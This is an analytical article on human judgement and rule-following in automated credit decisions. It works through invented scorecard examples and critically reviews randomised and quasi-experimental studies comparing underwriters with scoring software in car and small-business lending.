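# Human judgement and rule-following in automated credit decisions

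## How a credit decision is made, and where judgement enters

Credit scoring uses an applicant's data to predict how likely they are to repay a loan. The prediction is a single number, the score. The lender sets a cut-off score and, in the simplest case, lends to applicants who reach it and rejects the rest. A decision is automated when the score and a set of fixed rules settle the outcome and no person decides the individual case. People still have several roles in lending that uses these systems. An underwriter decides whether to grant a loan and on what terms. A loan officer deals with the applicant and enters the data, and in some banks also makes the decision. A reviewer checks the software's output before or after it takes effect.

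### From the loan officer's opinion to the scorecard

Before credit scoring, a loan officer met the applicant and decided whether to lend based on an opinion of the person's character and prospects. Two officers could easily disagree about the same person. According to *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, the first scoring models were by then more than fifty years old. Banks liked them because they were fast and cheap and made it easier to apply the same criteria to everyone. By 1997 banks were scoring applicants for every kind of retail credit, including cards, car loans, mortgages and small-business loans.

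Much of this growth relied on the credit bureaus, companies that collect lenders' monthly reports on how borrowers are paying. Fair, Isaac and Company devised models that turn a bureau file into a FICO score, which in its classic form runs from 300 to 850 and ranks people by their likelihood of falling seriously behind within 24 months. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025), a study of US car loans, found that Capital One and Ford Credit relied almost entirely on automated underwriting, while Nissan's finance arm still underwrote more than half of its loans by hand and Fifth Third Bank underwrote all of them that way. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a study of German practice by the Berlin research institute HIIG, found that most banks there still use rigid if-then rules and that adaptive AI is not yet in wide use.

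### One application, step by step

According to Khoei, about nine in ten US car loans go through the dealer. After the buyer chooses a car, the dealer's finance agent sends an electronic application to one or more lenders. It lists the buyer's address, monthly income, housing payments and Social Security number, and the details of the car and the proposed loan. Every later step depends on these entries, and both staff and applicants can learn which of them change a score.

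The lender then obtains a credit report from one of the three national bureaus. If the applicant has enough history, the report comes with a FICO score. Many lenders also compute their own score from the bureau data. Software combines the scores with other figures, such as the loan amount relative to the car's value and the monthly payment relative to income, and then approves the application, refuses it, or refers it to a person.

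An application goes to an underwriter when either a credit term falls outside the limits for automatic approval or the data are incomplete or inconsistent, as when the Social Security number does not match the address. The underwriter does not see everything that went into the software's recommendation. He or she works from the application, the bureau report, the lender's written guidelines and any past dealings with the applicant, and may call the dealer to clear up a discrepancy. The underwriter can approve the application, reject it, or approve it with conditions, such as a larger down payment or a cheaper car.

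Other markets use the same structure under different names. For mortgages that the US Federal Housing Administration insures, the scoring system returns "Accept" or "Refer", and a person must manually underwrite any loan marked "Refer". The German banks that HIIG studied use a traffic-light system. Green means approval, red means refusal, and yellow sends the case to a risk analyst, who is an underwriter in the sense used here. Loan officers at the front desk can see the scores but have no authority over green or red cases. In some jurisdictions, a refused applicant also has a legal right to ask for a person to review the decision.

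### A small scorecard

A credit score can be quite simple to calculate. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024, with text dating from 2007), a chapter of the examiners' manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another US bank supervisor, explains the classic method. The lender takes a handful of questions about the applicant, gives each possible answer a number of points, and adds up the applicant's points. The card below and its two applicants, Daniel and Ruth, are invented. The cut-off is 130 points.

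| Question | Points for each answer | Daniel | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with current employer | under 1 year: 10; 1 to 4 years: 25; 5 years or more: 40 | 3 years: 25 | 6 years: 40 |
| Missed payments in the past two years | none: 60; one: 30; two or more: 0 | none: 60 | one: 30 |
| Share of card limits in use | under 30%: 45; 30 to 70%: 25; over 70%: 5 | 40%: 25 | 20%: 45 |
| Time at present address | under 2 years: 10; 2 years or more: 20 | 4 years: 20 | 1 year: 10 |
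| **Total** | | **130** | **125** |

Daniel gets the loan and Ruth does not. Had she moved house a year earlier she would have scored 135 and got it too.

The card has no place for two further facts. Ruth missed her payment because she was in hospital, and she paid as soon as she came home. Daniel's employer has just announced that it is closing the plant where he works. An underwriter who knew both facts might well reverse both decisions.

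Economists distinguish between the hard information on the card and the soft information left off it. Liberti and Petersen (2019), in *Information*, define hard information as quantitative, easy to store and transmit impersonally, and with content that does not depend on who collected it. Soft information is knowledge about an applicant that is difficult to record as a number. Ruth's one missed payment is hard information, and the reason she missed it is soft. A lender could make some of that reason hard by adding a box for "missed payment due to illness", but somebody would then have to decide what counts as illness and check the claim.

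Hard information can also be wrong. The FDIC points out that some banks have not reported their customers' credit limits to the bureaus, and a scoring model may then use a customer's highest past balance in place of the missing limit. Daniel could appear to be using over 70 per cent of his credit. His total would then fall to 110, and he would be rejected because his own bank had not reported his limit.

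An underwriter's decision to go against the score is called an override. FICO's *Model Management Best Practices* distinguishes low-side overrides, where the lender approves someone who scored below the cut-off (Ruth), from high-side overrides, where the lender declines someone who scored above it (Daniel).

### The choices behind the card

Before Ruth applies, people have already made many judgements that affect her application. Someone decided what the score should predict. The FDIC's examiners expect lenders to sort past accounts into good and bad, but banks define these differently. For customers with sound credit histories, a bad account is commonly one that fell 90 days or more behind or that the bank wrote off. A bank that used 30 days instead would get a different scorecard.

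Someone also had to choose the past accounts. A typical sample has at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have paid, and lending to them just to find out would cost too much, so modellers make assumptions about how they would have behaved, a procedure known as reject inference. The modellers then narrow hundreds of possible questions to the few that predict best, excluding those the law forbids, such as race, and use statistical methods to set the points.

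Scores only rank people, so to set a cut-off a lender needs records of how past borrowers at each score turned out. Suppose that 5 in 100 accounts went bad among borrowers who scored 130 to 134, Daniel's range, and 6 in 100 among those who scored 125 to 129, Ruth's range, and that a good account earns the bank $100 while a bad one costs it $1,800. A hundred loans in Daniel's range earn 95 × $100 = $9,500 and lose 5 × $1,800 = $9,000, for a profit of $500. A hundred loans in Ruth's range earn $9,400 and lose $10,800, for a loss of $1,400. Lending breaks even when about 5.3 in 100 accounts go bad, so the bank sets the cut-off at 130.

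If the bank became better at recovering debts and lost only $1,500 on each bad account, it would make $400 on every hundred loans in Ruth's range. It would lower the cut-off to 125 and approve her, although nothing about her had changed. The FDIC describes this choice as a balance between approvals and losses that management strikes according to its appetite for risk. A bank may also have an underwriter review every application that scores within a set band around the cut-off. With a band from 120 to 139, the underwriter would review both Daniel's and Ruth's applications.

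### Following a rule and exercising judgement

In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991) explains why rules go wrong in cases like these two. He treats a rule as a generalisation with a purpose behind it. The purpose of a minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, is to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. Age is bound to be an imperfect proxy for responsibility, so the rule excludes some careful fifteen-year-olds (it is over-inclusive) and misses some reckless adults (it is under-inclusive). In the same way, a rule of refusing everyone below 130 excludes Ruth, who would probably repay, and misses Daniel, who may soon have no wage.

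For Schauer, a decision-maker treats something as a rule when they apply it even in cases where it fits badly. A waiter who admits the guide dog because it will obviously bother no one is treating the sign as a rule of thumb, a summary of what the restaurant usually wants. Schauer calls this particularistic decision-making. Following a rule means applying it without asking whether it serves its purpose in the case at hand, while exercising judgement includes deciding whether the rule was made for that case.

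Few real arrangements sit at either extreme. Schauer describes an intermediate kind of decision-maker, who looks for the best result in each case but counts the value of having a rule as one of the reasons to weigh. For example, an underwriter may be able to override the score but usually hold back because a bank with a steady cut-off is easier to run. Schauer also contrasts a police officer who must ticket everyone driving above 55 miles an hour with one who is told to "ensure safe driving" and so has far more power. His book of the same year, *Playing by the Rules* (Schauer, 1991), defends rules as devices for allocating power among decision-makers. A cut-off does this by moving the decision from the underwriter to whoever set the number.

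The historian Lorraine Daston describes rules that include discretion, whereas Schauer's picture can make discretion seem to begin only where a rule gives way. In *What Are Rules For?*, an interview with Desai-Geller, she distinguishes thick rules, which demand discretion, from thin rules, which leave very little room for it and assume a stable world. Her model of a thick rule is the sixth-century Rule of Saint Benedict, under which the abbot adjusts the monastery's regulations to the individual monk. According to a review of her book in the Sydney Review of Books, the abbot's discretion was an integral part of the rule.

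The distinction between thin and thick rules helps separate referral from override in lending, which people tend to lump together. A bare cut-off is a thin rule. A credit policy that refers every yellow case to a risk analyst is thicker, because it includes a place for judgement. An analyst who approves a yellow case is therefore following the policy, while an underwriter who approves a red case is overriding it. Exceptions can be hard to classify in practice. One bank adviser told HIIG's researchers about parents on parental leave, whom he would never have expected to get a mortgage. A caseworker found their situation understandable and told him to process the application manually. It is unclear from the anecdote whether the bank's policy was working as intended or a sympathetic colleague was bypassing it.

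Daston's remark about a stable world applies here because a scorecard relies on data that are already old when a bank starts to use it. She points out that modellers train algorithms on past examples, so the fit gets worse when the future differs from the past.

### Broken legs

People do not necessarily use their discretion well. In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what a person will do, which Grove and Meehl describe in a later review. The statistical way puts the facts into an equation or a table to get a probability. The clinical way, named with psychologists and their patients in mind, relies on an expert's informal judgement, "in the head". About twenty studies had compared the two by 1954, and in every one the statistical method did at least as well as the expert.

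None of these studies was about lending. In passages reproduced in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl notes that all but one predicted success in training or schooling, return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis, and he thinks it too early for a sweeping conclusion. The result has held up well since. According to lecture notes from the University of Minnesota, Meehl's own university, it holds across many fields, even where the expert has extra information such as an interview.

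Meehl did see one clear way for a person to beat the formula. Suppose an equation accurately predicts whether someone will go to the cinema this week, but an observer learns that the person has broken a leg. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to have shown up in the data, so the observer should ignore its output and predict that the person will stay home. Daniel's plant closure is this kind of fact, and Ruth's hospital stay may be too.

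People find too many exceptions. The psychologists Robyn Dawes and David Faust returned to the example with Meehl in 1989, and CogSci Summaries quotes them: "When operating freely, clinicians apparently identify too many 'exceptions'." The Minnesota notes also state that experts allowed to overrule a formula do worse than the formula alone.

The invented figures above show how this can happen to a conscientious underwriter. A broken leg is a good reason to depart from a prediction because anyone can see it and it is almost certain to prevent an evening out. Ruth's story is weaker evidence, because it helps only if people who go on to repay have such stories more often than people who default. If defaulters have equally good explanations for their missed payments, the applicants the underwriter approves because of their stories will go bad at the same rate as everyone else in Ruth's range,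 6 in 100. At $1,800 per bad account, the bank will lose an average of $14 on each applicant approved this way. To make these approvals profitable, the underwriter needs more than sympathy to pick out a group in which fewer than about 5.3 in 100 go bad.

Bank supervisors are also suspicious of overrides. In 1997 the OCC listed excessive overrides among the problems its examiners were finding, and the FDIC considers a high volume of them equivalent to having no cut-off. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second Review Process* warns that underwriters may be discriminating unlawfully if they make exceptions for some applicants but not for others in the same position. But it also says that overrides may be frequent because the score does not match what the lender is trying to do.

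Lenders can't easily find out which explanation is right. If the bank approves Ruth against the score, it will learn in time whether she repays, but if it declines Daniel against the score, it won't learn whether he would have. FICO advises lenders with many high-side overrides to approve a few of those applicants anyway and see whether they repay.

So the general findings favour the formula, but they come mostly from clinics, schools and prisons, and they don't rule out that an underwriter may do better by correctly spotting a decisive fact the formula omits. Evidence from lending is needed to show whether automated scoring displaces human judgement and with what results, how applicants and the staff who serve them change their behaviour once a score determines the outcome, and when a human reviewer can notice that an automated output is wrong.

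## Underwriters and an algorithm compared at random: a subprime car lender

A lender's own records are usually a poor guide to whether software lends better than people, because the two seldom handle the same applications. If a bank automates the easy cases and sends the rest to underwriters, the underwriters' loans will default more often, however skilled they are. One US car lender avoided this problem. Around the turn of 2013, it installed a system that could do an underwriter's entire job, then assigned each application at random, with even odds, to the system or to an underwriter. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, compared the loans from each group.

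The lender is one of the ten largest in US car finance and buys loans from more than 4,000 dealerships. It specialises in subprime borrowers, people with weak credit records. These borrowers paid about 19 per cent interest on average, and about 23 in 100 had defaulted by the time the data ended. According to slides that Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) presented at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, about 2 million applications entered the experiment and roughly 140,000 became loans.

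### The auction and the underwriter's pay

Few applications became loans, partly because the lender had to compete for them. In this market the dealer makes the loan to the car buyer and immediately sells it to a lender. Interested lenders submit bids, and the dealer chooses the bid it prefers among those the buyer will accept. A lower interest rate makes a bid more attractive but earns the lender less for the same risk.

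The underwriters had financial incentives to do well. Sasha Indarte (2021), a Wharton economist who discussed *Rise of the Machines* at a conference, notes that they earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment that depended on how their loans performed.

The $41 can reward an underwriter for reducing the lender's profit, as an invented example shows. Suppose she bids on 100 similar applications. At one interest rate she wins 30 auctions and each loan earns the lender $4,000. At a slightly lower rate she wins 32 and each loan earns $3,700. The lower rate cuts the lender's profit from $120,000 to $118,400 but raises her contract pay from $1,230 to $1,312. The quarterly payment gives her a reason to choose the higher rate, though probably a weak one on any single bid.

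Underwriters and the system also set prices differently. In the article's online appendix, Jansen and colleagues explain that the lender gave its underwriters guidelines for sorting applicants into a few risk tiers, each with its own interest rate. The system put the same kinds of facts into an equation from a regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate the risk of default directly. So the experiment compared the system with underwriters who were already using their discretion within a rather coarse rule, not with free judgement.

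### Higher profits and fewer defaults

Jansen and colleagues measure profit as the present value of what the borrower pays and what the lender recovers after any default, minus what the lender paid for the loan. They divide this by what the lender paid. The underwriters' loans earned 26.4 per cent on this measure. The system's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, a relative improvement of 10.2 per cent. For every $10,000 the lender put in, the profit was about $2,910 instead of $2,640.

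The default rate on the system's loans was also 1.6 percentage points lower, a 6.8 per cent reduction from a base of about 23.5 per cent. Yet their interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher. Lenders normally charge more for riskier loans, so one would expect loans with higher rates to default more often.

The higher rates cannot explain the whole gap in profit. A borrower who pays off a loan steadily over five or six years owes about half of it on average. An extra 0.44 points of interest a year therefore adds up to a little over 1 per cent of the loan, and less after defaults and early repayments. The rest must come from other sources, such as the lower default rate. The lender also recovered slightly more from selling the cars when the system's loans defaulted.

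Only about 19,000 of the 141,000 loans had passed their original end date when the data ended. For loans still running, the researchers estimated the remaining payments with a model built on more than 15 years of the lender's earlier loans. The model was only moderately accurate. Given one loan that defaulted and one that did not, it rated the defaulted loan as riskier about 71% of the time. But the result does not depend on the model, because the system's lead in profit was 2.5 points among the 19,000 loans that needed no forecast.

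The lender randomised applications, but the researchers could only compare loans, which had already come through an approval decision and an auction. The 2.7-point lead in profit therefore measures the effect of giving the system the whole job, including choosing applicants and setting the price. Jansen and colleagues also compared loans with similar borrowers, cars, terms and dealers. The lead in profit was still 2.4 points and the gap in defaults grew to 2.1 points, so the system wasn't just picking applicants who looked safer on paper.

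The system did not raise profit per loan by making far fewer loans. It had underwritten 49 per cent of the approximately 122,000 loans for which the researchers had local population data, so the underwriters' cheaper bids had brought in few extra loans, if any.

### Bunching at 125 per cent

Jansen and colleagues suggest that the underwriters may have done worse because they faced a conflict of interest or because they had trouble weighing so many facts at once. A lender could fix the first problem with a better pay scheme, without replacing anyone, but that would do much less for the second.

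The researchers looked for a conflict of interest using one of the lender's cut-offs, a loan-to-value ratio of 125 per cent. This ratio is the loan divided by the value of the car, so a $17,500 loan on a $14,000 car is exactly at the cut-off. To lend to a high-risk borrower above it, an underwriter needed an exception and had to charge a higher rate, which made the bid less likely to win. An underwriter who wanted to win auctions would therefore have a strong reason to favour risky borrowers just below the cut-off.

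The underwriters' loans did bunch there. Between 124.5 and 125 per cent, the underwriters' borrowers had worse credit scores and more past bankruptcies than the system's, whereas elsewhere in the range from 122.5 to 127.5 per cent they had better scores and fewer bankruptcies. The underwriters did not charge for the extra risk. Among loans within one point of the line, their rates were lower than the system's on both sides, and the gap was 0.27 percentage points wider below the line.

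Within three years, the underwriters' loans just below the line had defaulted 6.5 percentage points more often than their other loans in the range, while the system's loans showed no such rise. The system's lead in profit was 7.5 points just below the line, compared with 2.3 points elsewhere in the range.

Dealers might have caused the bunching by exaggerating the value of cars, which would lower the ratio. To check this, Jansen and colleagues estimated each car's value from its age, mileage, model and warranty, and found no sign of inflated values just below the line. Random assignment also makes this explanation less likely, since exaggeration by dealers should have affected both groups.

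This is good evidence that the cut-off distorted the underwriters' lending, but weaker evidence that they were chasing commission. According to the appendix, lenders draw their tiers in different places. Suppose this lender's cheaper tier runs up to 125 per cent and a rival's stops at 120. An underwriter who follows the price list will underbid the rival on every risky borrower between 120 and 125 per cent, and will win too many of the worst loans near the top of the tier. This would happen even if she were on a fixed salary. The cause would then be the coarse rule she was given, and a finer rule would correct the problem even if a person applied it.

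The bunching also can't explain most of the overall result. Among loans in the same narrow range but away from the line, the system led by 2.3 points, nearly as much as across all loans. A conflict of interest could still have affected those loans, because $41 per contract is a reason to bid low on any loan, but the test at 125 per cent does not show that it did.

### Loans that are difficult to judge

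The evidence for limited capacity comes from comparing easy loans with difficult ones. If underwriters struggle to combine many facts, they should fall further behind the system when those facts conflict. Jansen and colleagues divided borrowers into thirds by credit score and by debt-to-income ratio. The table gives the system's lead in profit for each combination, in percentage points.

| Debt-to-income ratio | Low credit score | Medium credit score | High credit score |
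|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5.31 | 3.52 | 2.44 |
| Medium | 3.98 | 2.92 | 2.45 |
| Low | 2.39 | 1.77 | 2.64 |

The algorithm's lead over the underwriters was largest for borrowers with low scores and heavy debts, where one might expect an experienced person to be most useful. The published article describes the two as performing similarly on simple, low-risk loans. On these figures, that slightly overstates the underwriters' performance, since the algorithm led in every cell.

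A risky loan can be easy to judge, as when the borrower is almost certain to default. The researchers therefore built a separate measure of complexity from the lender's loans before the experiment. For each loan, they calculated how far a forecast of default had missed the actual outcome, then worked out which kinds of loan tended to produce large misses. The system's lead grew with complexity, but once they allowed for complexity, the lead did not grow with the likelihood of default. This is the best evidence for the capacity explanation, because the pattern would be the opposite if underwriters were simply taking on too much risk.

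The system also priced similar loans more consistently. Its interest rates were closer to those predicted from the recorded characteristics of the borrower and car. The difference was small, about 0.06 of a standard deviation. An underwriter who had learned something useful from a dealer would also look inconsistent on this measure.

Indarte questions whether complexity separates the two explanations, since complex loans may also be easier to manipulate. An underwriter who wants to push a loan through can do so more easily when nobody can say exactly what the right price is. She suggests checking whether the bunching at 125 per cent is stronger among complex loans, and whether the underwriters do better than the system at maximising underwriters' pay. If they do, they are good at weighing facts but are aiming at something other than the lender's profit.

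Indarte raises a third possibility, that people are more cautious than software and settle for safer loans with lower returns. The higher default rate on the underwriters' loans makes this unlikely.

### What the experiment leaves open

The researchers had no data on rejected applicants, so they could not check the random assignment in the usual way, by confirming that the two groups of applicants looked alike before anyone made a decision. Indarte proposed looking at details that should not affect underwriting, such as the application date. The published appendix adjusts for the day of the week and the day of the month, and the system's lead stays at 2.4 points. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the two groups of applicants were alike.

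The missing applicants also make it harder to judge the decisions themselves. Daniel and Ruth, the invented applicants in the previous section, illustrate two mistakes a lender can make, and this experiment records only one of them. If the system turned away many people like Ruth who would have repaid, we could not tell from the profits on its approved loans. Higher profits also don't mean that borrowers were better off, since those who got loans through the system paid higher rates, even when Jansen and colleagues compared them with similar borrowers.

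Indarte also warns that algorithmic lending can widen racial disparities. In the appendix, the system's share of loans hardly varied with the share of Black, Asian or Hispanic workers in the dealership's postal area. This test is crude because it does not measure the race of individual applicants or show who was refused.

It is also unclear how far the result applies elsewhere. It comes from one firm in the fairly calm economy before the pandemic, so it does not show how the system would perform in a sudden downturn. Indarte doubts that an algorithm would do as well with small-business loans, where soft information matters more. Car loans may also be unusually easy to predict because borrowers need their cars to get to work, and so have less reason to stop paying when they could afford to continue. If rival lenders adopt similar systems, competition may reduce the extra profit.

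The most important objection to the conflict-of-interest argument is that the lender tested underwriters under only one pay scheme. Underwriters who earned nothing per contract might have matched the system, at least on simple loans. An experiment that varied their pay could settle this. Cole et al. (2011) paid loan officers to assess real loan applications under incentives that the researchers assigned, and collected 14,675 decisions.

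On the other hand, the lender's pay scheme was not unusual. *Do Loan Officers Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards*, a study of a large US bank, reports that most loan officers still earned a salary plus a bonus for the volume of loans they made. A lender deciding whether to automate is more likely to have underwriters like these than ideally paid ones. Automation also removes only the underwriter's conflict of interest. Other people still gain from an approval, including staff who enter the data and may change it to get a better score.

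### An African bank that let staff overrule the score

A second randomised trial produced results less favourable to scoring. Gietzen (2017), in *Credit Scoring vs. Expert Judgment*, studied a small-business lender in an unnamed African country. From May to August 2015, the bank introduced credit scoring at a randomly chosen half of its 28 branches. The loans averaged a little over $600 and carried interest of more than 60 per cent a year.

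At the other branches, loan officers continued to visit each applicant's business. They looked over the premises, worked out income and expenses with the owner, drew up a simple balance sheet, and took the case to a credit committee that they sat on. They could see the applicant's credit bureau report, but not a score.

At the scoring branches, software calculated a score from the bureau data alone. A traffic-light system like the one at the German banks sorted the applications. Those between green and red went through the old procedure, as did those from applicants with too little credit history. Extra rules could trigger a red light, for example if the applicant was in default elsewhere. Roughly 65 per cent of applications were green, 15 per cent red and 20 per cent in between. Staff could override the system if management approved.

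Scoring made rejection 5.9 percentage points more likely, when the bank was rejecting about 8 in 100 applications overall. The difference nearly disappeared when the remaining branches adopted scoring in September, which suggests that the system caused it. Borrowers at the scoring branches were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fall more than 30 days behind at some time during the loan, against an average of about 25 per cent, but this difference was not statistically significant.

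Gietzen concludes that scoring did not reduce the quality of the loans, but his data are too imprecise to support that firmly. Whole branches adopted the system together, and there were only 28 of them, so the 22,000 loans in the analysis provide much less information than their number suggests. The usual margin of error around the 3.2-point gap runs from a fall of nearly 3 points to a rise of about 9. The scoring branches already had more late payers before the trial, but only by about half a point to a point, so this explains little of the gap.

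The main argument for scoring at this bank is that it saves money. A score cost about $2, far less than sending an officer to visit a business. Gietzen assumed that scoring would cut operating costs by a tenth and leave defaults unchanged, and found that it was profitable on loans from just under $100. It lost money on very large loans, where refusing a good customer is expensive, but the bank made few of these. With his formula and a 7 per cent profit margin, the bank gains about $11 on a $600 loan. If the 3.2-point rise in late payment were real, and the bank lost half the loan each time, the gain would shrink to less than $2. Losing half is a pessimistic assumption, since many late borrowers eventually pay, but the gain depends heavily on the size of that rise, which the trial could not measure precisely.

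The American car lender's system replaced the underwriter, whereas the African bank's staff often ignored theirs. In the scoring branches, staff rejected only 37 per cent of red-light applications and approved the rest. The red-light loans they approved were 5.4 percentage points more likely to become late than approved green-light loans. But 73 per cent of these red-light borrowers never fell more than 30 days behind, so rejecting every red-light application would have excluded many people who paid reasonably well.

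When staff at the scoring branches followed a red light, they do not seem to have picked out the worst cases. The other branches approved nearly all the applicants whom the system would have rejected, and 27.3 per cent of those borrowers became late. The scoring branches rejected many more such applicants, yet 27.1 per cent of those they approved became late. If staff had been good at telling bad risks from good ones, the borrowers they approved should have done better.

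Loan officers overrode the system for very different reasons. Many overrides corrected a mistake, because the system had rejected an applicant for an outstanding loan at the bank that the officer could verify had already been repaid. But Gietzen also interviewed officers who did not trust the computer, or who worried about their lending volume because it still partly determined their pay after the bank automated the recommendation. Gietzen could not tell these overrides apart in the data, so the 5.4 points include both sound corrections and loans that officers approved to protect their pay.

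## Automated approval when the economy changed: car loans in the pandemic

The subprime car lender's system outperformed its underwriters in calm years, when past loans predicted future ones fairly well. In the spring of 2020, that stopped being true for US lenders within weeks. Lockdowns put millions out of work, and government relief then gave households cash and let many borrowers postpone payments. Khoei used the pandemic to test whether underwriters protect a lender when its model's data no longer apply.

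### Which lenders had automated

Her data come from reports that lenders file with the Securities and Exchange Commission when they bundle car loans and sell them to investors. The reports record whether software or a person underwrote each loan. She kept about 4.45 million loans on new cars from January 2018 to December 2022.

Software underwrote about 84 per cent of these loans, but lenders differed widely. CarMax, Capital One, Ford Credit and Mercedes-Benz's finance arm had automated almost everything, while only Fifth Third Bank had automated little or nothing. Toyota, Honda, BMW and Ally used both software and human underwriters, and before the pandemic the mixed lenders as a group automated about three-quarters of their loans. General Motors' finance arm relied on software far more than Nissan's, although both lend mainly to buyers of their parent companies' new cars.

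The overall share of automated loans barely changed between 2018 and 2022, so these differences do not look like stages in a gradual switch to software. Khoei suggests that lenders with close ties to dealers keep underwriters because underwriters can use what a dealer tells them and can handle deals that include insurance or servicing. She also thinks some lenders expect underwriters to cope better than software in a crisis, and she tests this idea.

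### Comparing borrowers on either side of a cut-off

Unlike the subprime lender, the lenders in Khoei's data did not assign applications at random, so she looked for cases where a lender's rules treated nearly identical borrowers differently.

She sorted each lender's loans into 10-point bands of FICO score and looked for sudden rises in the share that software underwrote. She found them at two lenders: Nissan's finance arm, where the share jumped by 16 percentage points at a score of 720, and Volkswagen's, where it jumped by 20 percentage points at 660 and 24 at 700. A borrower who scores 721 is much like one who scores 719, but software is more likely to decide the first case. She took the 179,968 loans within 20 FICO points of these cut-offs and compared defaults above and below them, before and after the pandemic began. Before the pandemic, neither borrowers' incomes nor the share who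 had a co-borrower jumped at the cut-offs.

Crossing a cut-off changed the underwriting method for only a few borrowers. Before the pandemic, software underwrote 33 per cent of the loans above the cut-offs and 21 per cent of those below, and people underwrote the rest. After adjusting for the score itself and other differences, she found that crossing a cut-off raised the chance of automation by 8.5 percentage points before the pandemic and 5.6 points during it. Her method, a fuzzy regression discontinuity, assumes that any jump in defaults at the cut-off comes entirely from the borrowers whose underwriting method changed, so it divides the jump in defaults by the jump in automation.

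She found no significant difference between the two methods for loans made before the pandemic. Automated loans then did worse relative to manual ones, by 3.6 percentage points within 12 months, 9.1 within 24 months and 14.3 within 36 months. The 12-month result is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level.

At 36 months, the usual margin of error around the earlier finding of no difference runs from automated loans defaulting about 11 percentage points less often to about 15 points more often. Khoei considers the finding consistent with the experiment by Jansen and colleagues, in which software had its largest advantage among borrowers with low credit scores, because borrowers near her cut-offs had higher scores, averaging 722. But her estimate is too imprecise to show whether software had done better, worse or the same.

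### Where the 14.3 points come from

Suppose 1,000 borrowers are just above a cut-off and 1,000 just below. During the pandemic, software underwrites 56 more loans in the upper group, and that group has 8 more defaults than the pre-pandemic pattern would predict. If automation is the only cause, all 8 must come from those 56 loans, and 8 ÷ 56 is 14.3 per cent. The table reverses this calculation for each of the reported results.

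| Time since the loan began | Reported worsening of automated loans | Implied change at the cut-off (× 0.056) | Share of all loans in the sample that defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.6 points | 0.2 points | 0.3% |
| 24 months | 9.1 points | 0.5 points | 1.4% |
| 36 months | 14.3 points | 0.8 points | 2.7% |

The reported figures cannot be average gaps between automated and manual loans. The 24-month default rate near the cut-offs, calculated from Khoei's averages, fell from about 2.1 per cent for loans before the pandemic to roughly 0.6 per cent for later ones. Software underwrote about 40 per cent of the later loans. Even if every later default had been on an automated loan, fewer than 2 in 100 automated loans would have defaulted, too few for an average gap of 9.1 points.

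Her estimate applies only to the 56 borrowers in every 1,000 whose method depended on the cut-off. If 9 in 100 of those borrowers defaulted, they would account for 5 defaults, when 1,000 typical borrowers had only about 6. So small a group, with ordinary scores for this sample, is unlikely to have produced nearly all the defaults. The margin of error at 36 months runs from about 2.5 to 26 points, which is wide enough to include a more plausible figure.

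The fall in defaults also casts some doubt on the direction of the result. Before the pandemic, 2.5 per cent of borrowers below the cut-offs and 1.8 per cent of those above defaulted within 24 months. A gap like this is to be expected, because the borrowers above had scores 17 points higher on average. If defaults then fell by the same proportion on both sides, the gap would shrink from 0.7 percentage points to about 0.2. Borrowers above the cut-offs would lose 0.5 percentage points of their advantage even if neither people nor software made worse decisions. Dividing 0.5 by 0.056 gives about 9 percentage points, almost exactly the reported 24-month result.

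Khoei adjusts for credit scores, but her equation applies the same adjustment before and during the pandemic, so it would not remove this effect. The calculation here uses rounded averages, and the close match may be partly luck. She could test this explanation by letting the effect of the score differ between the two periods. Until then, the result fits her hypothesis but is weak evidence for it.

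### Other comparisons

Khoei also compared whole lenders. Default rates at the fully automated lenders rose relative to those at mixed lenders by 1.2 percentage points within 12 months, 1.9 within 24 and 2.6 within 36. These figures are more believable in size, and they cover borrowers with a much wider range of scores.

However, the two groups had very different default rates before the pandemic, when 0.4 per cent of loans from fully automated lenders defaulted within 12 months, compared with 2.5 per cent at mixed lenders. If relief payments had halved defaults everywhere, the rate would have fallen by 0.2 points at the automated lenders and 1.25 points at the mixed lenders. The automated lenders would then appear to have worsened by 1.05 points relative to the mixed lenders, which is most of the 1.2 points she found. She does let the effects of credit score and income vary over time in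 this comparison, which should remove part of the problem.

The worsening came mostly from borrowers with below-average scores. Khoei takes this as a sign that models failed for the people the pandemic hit hardest. The pattern could also arise because such borrowers default more often in normal times, so their default rates had further to fall.

An earlier draft, from July 2025, shows how much the estimates depend on the method. Khoei used only loans from January 2019 to September 2020. Near the cut-offs, she found that automated loans had worsened by 6 to 8 points at 36 months, but in a plain comparison of 312,410 loans, they had worsened by only 0.4 to 0.5 points. Automated loans in that comparison had previously defaulted 0.5 to 1.4 points less often than manual ones, so their advantage shrank but did not clearly reverse. She prefers the estimates near the cut-offs because lenders choose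 which loans to automate. That is a problem with the plain comparison, but its figures at least fit the number of defaults that occurred.

Khoei presented the same main findings at the American Finance Association's 2026 meeting.

### What the underwriters may have noticed

The proposed explanation is a large-scale version of the broken-leg case. Underwriters knew about the lockdowns from the news, but models trained on earlier years had no variable for them. According to Khoei, underwriters realised that payment relief and stimulus money had temporarily inflated credit scores, and they expected layoffs in the industries that had to close. They therefore offered smaller loans, shorter maturities and lower loan-to-value ratios, while the software continued to apply past patterns.

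This is plausible. Someone with a score of 720 in late 2020 might have lost their job and missed payments that did not count as missed. An underwriter who saw that the applicant worked for an airline could ask for a larger down payment. But the study has no interviews with underwriters or notes from their files, so Khoei infers their reasons from the loans.

The loan terms partly support the idea. Loan-to-value ratios and balances rose on automated loans relative to manual ones, although the result for balances is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The change in maturity was not statistically significant. The estimated rise in the loan-to-value ratio is 57 percentage points, but this is again a small change scaled up, from about 3 points at the cut-off.

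It is also unclear who changed the terms. Underwriters may have made smaller loans, or the lender may have started to allow larger loans to borrowers above the cut-off. If the lender made the change, defaults above the cut-off could rise whoever underwrote the loans, and the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of automation.

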